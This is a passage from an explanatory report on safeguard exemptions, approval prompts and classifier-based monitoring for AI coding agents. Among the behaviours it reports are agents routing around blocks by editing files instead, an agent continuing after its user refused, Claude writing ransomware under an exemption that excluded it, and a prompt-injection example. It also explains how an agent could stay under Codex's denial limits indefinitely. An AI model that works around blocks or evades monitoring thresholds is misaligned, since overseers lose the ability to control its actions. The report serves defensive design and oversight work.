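After approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, users then turn it on with a switch that is off by default. Software that uses the API can choose a level for each request. For older models, a request that didn't specify a level got the highest one available. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, it gets standard safeguards.

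The newer default is better because an approved tester doesn't need an exemption for ordinary programming, and the standard safeguards can still catch a mistake or a hidden instruction in a file.

OpenAI doesn't let members use Daybreak in products for customers. It has a separate scheme for security companies, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that an approved company's access doesn't pass to its clients.

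### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for minors

Age verification is a much smaller exemption because the provider has to establish only one fact about the user. If ChatGPT's age prediction misclassifies an adult as a minor, the adult can verify their age to lift the stricter rules. When OpenAI introduced age prediction widely in January 2026, it offered a selfie check through Persona, an outside identity company.

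#### Accuracy

Suppose ChatGPT misclassifies one in ten adults as minors and one in ten minors as adults, in line with OpenAI's internal tests. In a group of 900 adults and 100 minors, it would put 90 adults and 90 minors under the stricter rules, so half the people under those rules would be adults. It would treat the other ten minors as adults.

Verification can give the 90 restricted adults full access, but it does nothing about the ten minors who already have adult access, because nobody asks them to verify. If five of the 90 restricted minors pass the check with an older sibling's face or a parent's ID, 15 minors will have adult access instead of ten. An age check therefore needs to be good at detecting borrowed identities as well as estimating age.

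#### Privacy

OpenAI only needs to know whether the user is an adult, so an outside company could check a picture, answer yes or no, and then delete it. OpenAI would never need to connect a passport to a user's conversations. A cybersecurity programme can't protect privacy this well, because it relies on being able to connect an attack to a named person.

Some adults will still refuse to submit a selfie or an ID, particularly if they talk to ChatGPT about their health or relationships, so a provider can't assume that everyone who stays under the stricter rules is a minor or is happy with those rules.

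#### People without documents

A selfie check can help adults without a passport or driving licence. But facial age estimates are least useful near the age limit, so a 19-year-old may need a document more than a 50-year-old does. A provider could accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a bank or mobile operator.

If every check fails, the user can still use ChatGPT under the stricter rules. That is tolerable for most questions, but an adult whose age was guessed wrong could lose access to legitimate content indefinitely. OpenAI could reduce this harm by letting users appeal to a human reviewer.

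### How verification fails

#### Eligible people turned away

Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants to its single-tier programme by mistake. It can also turn down honest applicants for reasons they can't change. According to the earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are real risks, but a hospital's security team may be rejected because of the country it works in.

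OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. OpenAI says that if someone fails the identity check, its support staff can't reverse the decision or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but honest applicants can't tell whether the problem was their document, their camera or something else. OpenAI could tell them the general kind of problem without revealing how it detected it.

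Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. That helps applicants who can find better evidence, but not those whom the same check wrongly rejects again.

#### Lost access

OpenAI removed Blue from some individuals after correcting a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but those affected had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. If the error had let people through without a proper check, OpenAI had good reason to recheck them. It could still have shortened the interruption by prioritising their applications.

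Security conditions can lock out honest users too. Individuals who already had Daybreak had until 1 October 2026 to set up a hardware key, and those who no longer meet the requirements must repeat identity verification. Someone who loses their sign-in devices must wait 48 hours to recover the account with a saved recovery key. If they have also lost their recovery keys, they may never get back in.

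If an organisation exceeds Anthropic's user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in the developer console, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it removes enough people. Administrators count towards the limit, so a company that hurriedly adds staff during an attack could cut off its whole testing team. It would be safer to refuse the extra users and keep the exemption for everyone else.

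#### Stolen and shared accounts

Strong sign-in rules protect against stolen passwords, but they can't stop a member from letting a colleague use a computer that is already signed in. Malicious software on that computer may also be able to use the member's account, which is presumably why Anthropic's strictest tier requires malware protection on every device.

Companies can reduce sharing of the exemption by giving it only to people who need it. Anthropic recommends this, and its Enterprise and API customers can assign access by role or workspace. But on its Team plan, Defense Access applies to everyone in the organisation, so someone who stole an accountant's account would get the same exemption as a security analyst.

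Approved companies may also attract thieves by announcing their status. Those announcements are useful marketing, but they identify whose accounts are worth stealing.

#### Honest credentials and dishonest purposes

A tester can pass every check and later attack a network without permission. The passport, certificates and employer are real, and the requests look like those from an ordinary test. Monitoring may catch an unusual target or an attempt to steal data, but the provider usually doesn't know which networks the tester's clients own.

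The provider could require members to register each target before a test. Its monitoring could then compare requests with the registered targets, but the provider would learn who every client is and when their defences are being tested. OpenAI leaves this check to members. Its programme controls who can use which model, but OpenAI says it doesn't set the limits of a particular test.

The provider's own limits can also fail. In Helton's anecdote about the old single-tier programme, Claude wrote ransomware even though his approval excluded it.

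#### Capability passed to customers

A verified user can break the rules by building a scanner on the exempt model and selling access to it. The provider might notice many unrelated targets or an unusual amount of use, but a small reseller could look like a busy testing firm.

Customers can misuse even a permitted service. A criminal could hire the hospital testers to examine someone else's network, then use their report to break in. For managed services, Anthropic requires that the customer own or operate the systems, so the testers have to check this before they start. Human review of the finished work helps only if the reviewers also ask who will receive it.

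#### Missing figures

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives approval, rejection or abuse rates in its documentation for these programmes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the checks turn away honest applicants or how often approved members misuse the exemption, and a few anecdotes from users aren't enough to estimate either rate.

For each tier, a provider could publish how many applications it received and approved, the typical waiting time, how many rejected applicants later succeeded, and how many exemptions it withdrew for misuse. Few withdrawals could mean either that members rarely misuse their exemptions or that monitoring misses the misuse.

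## Asking the user to confirm at the moment of the block

A confirmation prompt covers one action, which the software shows to the user before carrying it out, whereas a provider grants an exemption before knowing how the user will use it. Confirmation prompts suit blocks that guard against the user's own mistakes, but they work only if the user reads them.

### Habituation

Habituation means that people stop reacting to something that keeps happening without consequences. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has learned to say yes, and will probably approve the next one before reading it.

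Skimming approval prompts can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous (both figures are hypothetical). Spending ten seconds on each prompt would take a developer more than half an hour a day and catch about one dangerous command per working week, so most people would start skimming.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3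 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

### How auto mode replaces most prompts

Auto mode began as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, and recent versions start new sessions in it on every plan.

The classifier works in two stages, like the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had correctly flagged, so the share of the 52 real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

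Anthropic tried other combinations before it settled on showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When it also included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach. When it showed only the agent's commands, the classifier missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs to see the user's messages to take an approval into account.

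#### What counts as approval

A user can clear many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites a project's shared history, and "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block because it doesn't identify the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier will block the next one unless the user made clear that the approval was ongoing.

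The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and mark one for retry. Claude Code then notifies the agent that it may try that action again. Finding the specific command in a list takes more effort than clicking "yes" on a prompt, so the user is less likely to approve it out of habit.

Users can also forbid actions in a message. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't decide for itself that the condition has been met. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the instruction, so a permission rule is safer for anything important.

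*Ajar* (2026) tested how much privilege several defences leave open to an agent. When the user's own message contained the instruction for an action, auto mode allowed every action tested. An override needs to work this way, but this also makes it risky for users to paste in instructions they found elsewhere, because the classifier may treat the pasted text as their own request.

#### When control returns to the user

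Claude Code switches from auto mode to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users can't change these limits. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run.

Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. They can also mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, which is why the limit exists. Users may find it hard to tell the two apart, and they receive the prompt just when a series of interruptions has made them impatient. A good prompt would therefore list the earlier blocks and the reason for each.

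Checking actions with a classifier first makes each remaining prompt more worth reading. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If Claude Code asked the user about every action, one prompt in 1,000 would involve a dangerous one. At the error rates in Anthropic's early tests, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If Claude Code asked only about those blocks, the user would see 48 prompts, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action. However, the user would not be asked about the other two dangerous actions.

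### What Anthropic found in August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions had started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either worked with them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the commands if 1% were dangerous. A researcher has to know which commands were dangerous to find out whether people read the prompts.

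Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do think about a question when it comes at a natural stopping point and concerns something they care about. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

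#### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

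The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught nearly everything the testers caught. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands the classifier let through, they would have stopped six. A designer therefore can't assume that a person will catch what a classifier misses, at least when the person is working through a long series of prompts.

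The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, but people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read the prompts, so part of the drop could come from differences between the testers.

The study has several other limits:

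- The environment was artificial. A tester had no project or customer data to lose, and might have been more careful with their own.
- The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or led them to assume that the vendor had made everything safe.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode's known weakness is an action that looks like part of the task but goes further than the user wanted, and this design hardly tests that.
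- Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in making auto mode the default.

These problems can't easily explain such a large gap, so the study is good evidence that routine prompts are a poor way to catch obviously dangerous commands. But the 13.6% probably isn't a good estimate of how often a developer would notice a threat to their own work.

#### Evidence from real sessions

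Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among auto mode sessions.

Some of that difference may come from the kind of work people do in each mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent is changing live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because users do their most dangerous work in them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live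 systems.

### Outside tests of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which systems the agent could touch or how much it could change. They then judged 253 actions that changed something.

Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command was unavailable, agents sometimes got the same result by making such an edit. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

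These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic drew its examples from real work, while Ji and colleagues set out to write difficult ones. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. But the test shows that asking the user is most useful when a request omits details such as which servers the agent may change. No classifier can work these out from the request, and the user can supply them in a few words.

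Another danger is prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run a second package, which steals data, before testing the code. A user would probably approve that command too, since installing packages is routine in programming.

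### People who don't write software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a similar comparison with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

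One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Design | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts for overreaching actions that users approved |
|---|---|---|---|
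| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model checks first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The first group saw the most prompts but did slightly better than the second group and best overall, which suggests that the number of prompts wasn't the main problem. However, a session of 18 prompts may be too short for people to become habituated, so the study doesn't show that prompts work well over a full day.

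The third group, whose members wrote their own rules, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed those decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison has weaknesses, because Yan recruited some of the group separately, and the group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had sent back to them. Still, designers can't assume that writing their own rules will make people block more.

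In the second group, the model had passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so those that ran did so because somebody approved them. If the software had blocked every uncertain case instead of asking, no overreaching action would have run, but three of the 11 actions the task required would also have failed.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 88% of users let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling, so users were clearly distinguishing between the actions.

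### Browser warnings

Web browsers asked people to confirm risky choices long before AI agents did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings, using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from real users. Some warned about malware or phishing. Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that the connection to a website was private. The table shows how often people continued to the site. The figure for Chrome's SSL warning comes from Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

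| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | 10% | 25% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

Users obeyed most malware and phishing warnings, so habituation doesn't make every warning useless. The large difference between Chrome and Firefox suggested that design mattered, though the two browsers also had different users. Firefox made people click four times to get past an SSL warning, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*.

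Felt and her colleagues at Google later tried to write an SSL warning that people would understand. They removed the technical terms and shortened the text, but understanding hardly improved. They also changed the layout so that the "Back to safety" button stood out and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing, according to SecurityWeek.

In a field experiment with more than 4,000 observations of each design, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning and 58.3% heeded the new one. Only 32.1% heeded a third design, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. After Google released the new warning, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. Felt concluded that opinionated design works where text fails.

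This is the best evidence here for making the safe choice the easy one, because it comes from a controlled experiment on real users and the effect lasted after release. But the design made people obey the warning without understanding why. That is good when the warning is correct, but when a website's owner has merely set up the site badly, the user loses access to a harmless page. The researchers also worried that some people wouldn't notice the "Advanced" button and so wouldn't find the override.

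### Drug alerts and emergency access to records

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about risks such as a possible drug interaction or allergy, but they can usually override the warning and continue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

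The review found that many overrides may have been justified. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may already have planned extra blood tests. The review attributed much of the problem to the software, which produced too many irrelevant alerts, explained them poorly and interrupted the doctors' work.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Two hospitals with the same override rate could therefore have very different safety records, because doctors at one may be rightly overriding bad alerts while doctors at the other ignore good ones.

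Hospitals also let staff open a patient's record without the usual permission, for instance when an unconscious patient arrives and no doctor has been assigned. Staff often call this "breaking the glass". *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) reports that staff in a Norwegian hospital system had used the override to open the records of 54% of the patients, far too many for it to count as an exception.

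The hospitals relied on checking the logs later to deter snooping. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was not feasible, because the logs were huge and most of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. They couldn't establish how many overrides were justified. But the informative reasons showed which routine jobs the normal permissions had failed to cover, and the hospitals could use them to fix the permissions so that fewer people would need the override.

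### Designing the prompt

Designers should start by removing prompts that nobody needs. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers of browser warnings to limit how many warnings people see. In a coding agent, the software can show fewer prompts by letting harmless actions through or by giving the classifier better information about the company's systems. Yan's results suggest that this isn't enough on its own, since users with fewer prompts still approved many overreaching actions.

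#### Describe the effect

A confirmation prompt should tell the user what the action will do. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But each project has its own definition of `clean`, and one project's definition could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why neither a person nor a classifier can judge such a command from its text.

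Their system, Caper, first runs the command inside a disposable copy of the agent's workspace, with the network switched off. It records which files changed and whether the command read any passwords or tried to connect to the internet. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. They built the test themselves and used an OpenAI model as the classifier in their version of auto mode, so the results may not match those of Anthropic's own product. Caper can't undo anything that leaves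 the workspace, such as a sent email.

Caper gives its report to a model, but a prompt could show the same facts to a person. "This will delete 214 source files, and there is no backup" is much easier to judge than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone and warn more strongly when it can't.

The prompt should also explain how the action differs from the request. The prompts in Yan's study described each action neutrally, and users approved many actions they hadn't asked for. When a classifier flags an action, the prompt could read, "You asked me to clean up old branches. This deletes copies that your colleagues use." That wording gives the user the fact they need to decide, though none of these studies tested it.

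#### Make the safe choice easy

The Chrome experiment supports making the safe option prominent and requiring an extra step for the risky one. An agent's main button could be "Keep the files", and the override could be under "More options". Pressing Enter out of habit should then leave the files alone.

Hiding the override makes sense only when the classifier's blocks are usually right. If they are usually wrong, hiding it wastes people's time and encourages them to switch off the whole system, as users had done with prompts in a quarter of Claude Code sessions.

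#### Add effort for serious actions

A delay or a typed confirmation interrupts the habit of clicking. Firefox's four clicks are an example, but the comparison with Chrome doesn't separate their effect from the browsers' other differences. Sophos notes that extra clicks also annoyed people when the warning was a false positive.

A typed confirmation works best if the text changes each time, because people can learn to type "yes" as automatically as they click it. They have to look at the name of the branch they are about to overwrite if they must type it. Auto mode's rule that an approval must name the dangerous detail has much the same effect without needing a separate screen.

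These steps belong only on rare actions with serious consequences. If a developer has to type a name 50 times a day, they will start copying and pasting it.

#### Involve somebody else

A second person can catch a mistake that the first has stopped noticing. Programmers rely on this when they have a colleague review a change before merging it into the main program. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging a change that no human has approved and from approving its own changes.

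The second person needs time to check the action and must be free to reject it. Otherwise they will also get used to approving everything, and each person may assume the other has checked. Waiting for the second person also makes this method unsuitable for emergencies and routine commands.

#### Review the work afterwards

For actions that the user can undo, a review at the end is often better than many prompts along the way. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, so the user can review all the changes together and reject them without losing anything.

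Reviewing overrides later can't prevent irreversible harm, and the Norwegian logs show that review fails when there is too much to read. A company can keep review manageable by checking every override of the most serious blocks and a random sample of the rest. It should also record what the action did, since a reviewer learns nothing from a reason such as "needed for work".

#### Make "no" final

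A refusal should stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Anthropic tells its agent not to work around a block, but the agent may not follow that instruction. After a refusal, the software should ask whether the user objects to the command or to the whole goal, and apply the answer to later actions.

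### Deliberate misuse

Most of these designs depend on the user wanting to avoid the harm, so clearer warnings, safer defaults and typed confirmations do little against deliberate misuse. A provider can't use the large effects in the Chrome experiment to predict how attackers would respond.

A second person's approval can still help, as long as the attacker doesn't choose that person. Later review can also deter someone who has given their real name and has a job to lose, which is why hospitals use it to discourage staff from looking up a neighbour's records. It does much less to deter someone with an anonymous account that they can abandon after one request.

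## Testing whether overrides have weakened the rule

Reviewing overrides afterwards deters misuse only if the reviewers can find it. The review should also show the provider how much protection the guardrail still provides. Testing the classifier can't show that, because a classifier that recognises 95% of harmful requests will still score 95% even if users override every block.

The provider needs to know what share of harmful requests the guardrail layer still stops once people have had the chance to override it:

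*protection remaining = c × (1 − v)*

where *c* is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and *v* is the share of those caught requests that users override. If *c* is 95% and *v* is 30%, the layer stops 66.5% of harmful requests. The provider can measure *c* with test prompts before release, but it can estimate *v* only from real use.

### What to measure

Nobody can read *v* directly from a log, because the log doesn't show which requests were harmful. A provider has to piece it together from several figures, each of which can mislead:

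| Measure | What it helps to find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Sudden changes in the classifier or in what users ask | It falls when the classifier improves, but also when somebody loosens the threshold or when frequently blocked users leave |
| False positives among reviewed blocks | Legitimate work that the layer stops | People complain mostly about wrongful blocks, so reviewing only complaints makes the classifier look worse than it is |
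| Override rate by user and category | Rules that people routinely bypass | A high rate can mean bad blocks or careless users |
| Harm found after overrides | Overrides that should not have happened | It is zero if nobody looks, or if the harm happens where the provider can't see it |
| Age and use of exemptions | Access that nobody needs any more | A low average age can hide a few very old exemptions |
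| Appeals upheld | Mistakes that the provider admits | It leaves out everyone who gave up without appealing |

An overall override rate is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a coding agent's guardrail blocks 9,000 routine commands and 500 attempts to send data outside the company in a month. Users override 5% of the blocks on routine commands and 90% of the blocks on outgoing data. The overall override rate is only about 9.5%, even though the rule on outgoing data has almost stopped working.

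Even the 90% needs checking before anyone blames the users. If the company just moved its files to a new storage service, most of those blocks may be false positives, and an administrator should add the service to the trusted destinations. If many of the uploads went to personal accounts, the company has a real problem.

Exempt accounts also need separate figures. Suppose security testers cause 40% of an assistant's cybersecurity blocks and the provider exempts all of those testers. Cybersecurity blocks then fall by 40% although the classifier hasn't changed, and a manager who sees only the total might think the classifier had improved for everyone.

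To tell such causes apart later, the software has to record, at the time, which rule caused the block, which version of the classifier was running, who overrode the block, how long they took, and what the action did.

### Why the exempt configuration needs its own test

The protected configuration is the assistant with its normal safeguards, and the exempt configuration is the version an approved user gets. Attack tests on the protected configuration show little about the exempt one, because the classifier that stopped the attacks may be switched off there.

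Testing both configurations together can still miss a weakness in the exempt one. If exempt accounts send 2,000 of every million requests, 1,000 test attacks spread in proportion to traffic would include only two on the exempt configuration. Even if half of all attacks on that configuration succeeded, there would be a one-in-four chance that both test attacks failed.

Tests of the protected configuration measure how many harmful requests get through and how many legitimate ones the layer blocks. For the exempt configuration, the testers should check five things:

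- **Approved work goes through.** OpenAI's Daybreak Blue barely changed the results on advanced cybersecurity requests, because the main model still refused them.
- **Everything else stays blocked.** Helton's account of getting ransomware from Claude under an exemption that excluded it is the kind of failure this test should find.
- **Other accounts can't use the exemption.** Testers can try a colleague's account, an expired key and a project outside the approved scope.
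- **Monitoring notices misuse.** A tester can play a dishonest member, and the provider can measure how long its staff take to react.
- **Withdrawal works.** The exemption should end in sessions that are already running as well as in new ones.

The provider should repeat both sets of tests after every change to the model or the classifier. An update meant for ordinary users might block work that the exemption allows or never reach exempt accounts.

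Outside testers can make these results more credible. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to new models with important national security capabilities and to those models' safeguards. Such testers would also need an exempt account to find out what someone could do with a stolen one.

### Estimating harm from a sample

Suppose users overrode 6,000 blocks last month. The company picks 300 of these overrides at random, and reviewers find that three were harmful. That is 1% of the sample, so the best estimate for the month is 60 harmful overrides.

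Another random sample might easily have contained one or six harmful overrides instead of three. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 12 to 174 harmful overrides. If the company repeated the exercise many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true number at least 95% of the time.

Whether that range is narrow enough depends on what the company wants to decide. If each harmless override recovered one legitimate task, the override recovered 5,940 tasks and let through 60 harmful ones. It did more good than harm if a harmful override is less than 99 times as bad as a recovered task is good. At the ends of the interval, this threshold is about 500 or about 33. A company that considers a harmful override 10 times as bad can keep the override, and one that considers it 1,000 times as bad should remove it. A company that considers it 100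 times as bad can't decide from this sample.

#### How many to review

Reviewing four times as many overrides roughly halves the width of the interval. If the reviewers read 1,200 and found 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 60, but the interval would narrow to about 31 to 104. For an override with a harm rate near 1%, about 1,200 reviews a month is a reasonable target, because the result will show whether the total is nearer 30 or 100.

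Reviewers need a larger sample to detect rarer harm. If six of the 6,000 overrides were disastrous, a random sample of 300 would miss all six about 73% of the time, and reviewers would have to read about 2,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. As a rough rule, if reviewers find nothing harmful in *n* overrides, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. With 300 reviews, that is 1%, or 60 harmful overrides in the month.

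The company can usually review fewer overrides if it first groups them by how much damage they could do. If 400 of the 6,000 involved actions such as deleting live databases, it could review all 400 and a random 300 of the rest. Those 700 reviews would cover every high-damage override and give a rough estimate for the others.

Reviewers should also look into suspicious accounts, but they have to keep those results out of the estimate because accounts picked for looking suspicious are a poor guide to the others.

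#### Errors that a bigger sample won't fix

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge 1% of harmless overrides to be harmful, they will report about three harmful ones in 300 even if none were. A second reviewer should therefore check everything the first reviewer marks as harmful and some of what the first reviewer passed. Reviewers will also miss some harm because it happens later, for example if an attacker uses a piece of code months after the review.

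The interval also assumes that the overrides are independent. If one person made all three harmful ones, that person probably made others, and the estimated total depends heavily on whether the sample included that account. The company should then review all activity on that account and report the number of people involved as well as the number of overrides.

### Signs of weakening

Some warning signs appear in the logs before anyone reviews a sample. None proves misuse, so each should lead to a closer look instead of an automatic penalty.

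#### Exceptions become routine

If people override 80% of the blocks under a rule every month, the rule no longer describes what the organisation forbids. This had happened at the Norwegian hospitals where staff used emergency access for 54% of patients. The organisation should either openly permit the routine cases or start enforcing the rule. Otherwise, people learn that blocks don't mean much, and they may start overriding rules that matter more.

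#### Exemptions never expire

A company that grants ten exemptions a month and withdraws none will have 240 after two years. Some will belong to people who have changed jobs or finished the project they needed the exemption for. An old exemption can do more damage if it is broad, for example if it covers all servers instead of one.

It helps to count how many exemptions have no end date, how many have gone unused for 90 days, and how many have no named person responsible for them. Unused exemptions are the easiest to remove, because nobody benefits from them and someone who stole the account could still use them.

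#### A few accounts make most of the overrides

Suppose 1,000 people make the 6,000 overrides, and ten of them make 3,000. The average is six per person, but those ten average 300 each. If they are the security team, a narrow exemption with proper conditions would suit them better than 300 clicks a month. Otherwise, somebody may have stolen an account or written a script that approves everything.

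An attacker can use many accounts and keep each one close to the average, so an even spread of overrides across accounts does not rule out abuse.

#### People approve faster than they can read

Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word prompt. If approvals typically take two seconds, most people aren't reading the whole prompt. They may not need to if they recognise the command, so the company should compare approval times for familiar and unusual commands. If people take two seconds for both, habituation is the likely reason.

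The company can also test this directly by occasionally showing employees a prompt for a clearly dangerous action that can't run, as Anthropic did in its study of 1,053 testers. Employees should know that such tests happen, but not when.

#### An agent keeps trying

An agent can also put pressure on a rule by repeatedly attempting blocked actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent in Codex that reviews actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area where the coding agent works. This separate agent approves or denies those actions in place of the user.

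When this reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the coding agent not to pursue the same result by another route. According to OpenAI, Codex also interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit is useful because any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count. An agent that repeatedly had two actions denied and then one approved would never reach three in a row, but it would reach ten denials at its fourteenth review.

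An agent that is denied once in every six reviews would stay under both limits indefinitely. OpenAI applies the limits to a single turn, so a company should also count denials over whole sessions and projects to notice slower patterns.

### A reported rollback in Codex

Overrides can also rise suddenly when the provider makes the classifier worse. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, claims that this happened to the Codex reviewer in July 2026. According to the post, version 0.144.0 changed the reviewer's instructions on 9 July, and the reviewer then mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft. OpenAI reportedly restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2 on 13 July.

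The episode remains unconfirmed. The blog quotes an OpenAI release note about "rolling back a prompting regression", but the quoted note doesn't mention blocked uploads or other false positives. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), a third-party record of the software's releases, supports the date of 9 July but lists neither the safety change nor its reversal. The blog also collects complaints about a different OpenAI classifier for cybersecurity requests, which aren't evidence about the reviewer.

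The blog argues that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions will always improve such a reviewer. That is true, but a provider can still catch obvious failures. Programmers often upload code, so even a small collection of ordinary actions would include some uploads, and the provider could run the new reviewer on them before release. The provider should also run the old and new versions on known harmful actions, because reverting to the old version would lose any improvements in the new one.

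Recording the classifier's version with every override helps show whether an update changed the override rate. If overrides double on the day of an update, the update is a more likely cause than a sudden increase in carelessness.

### The bypass report of June 2026

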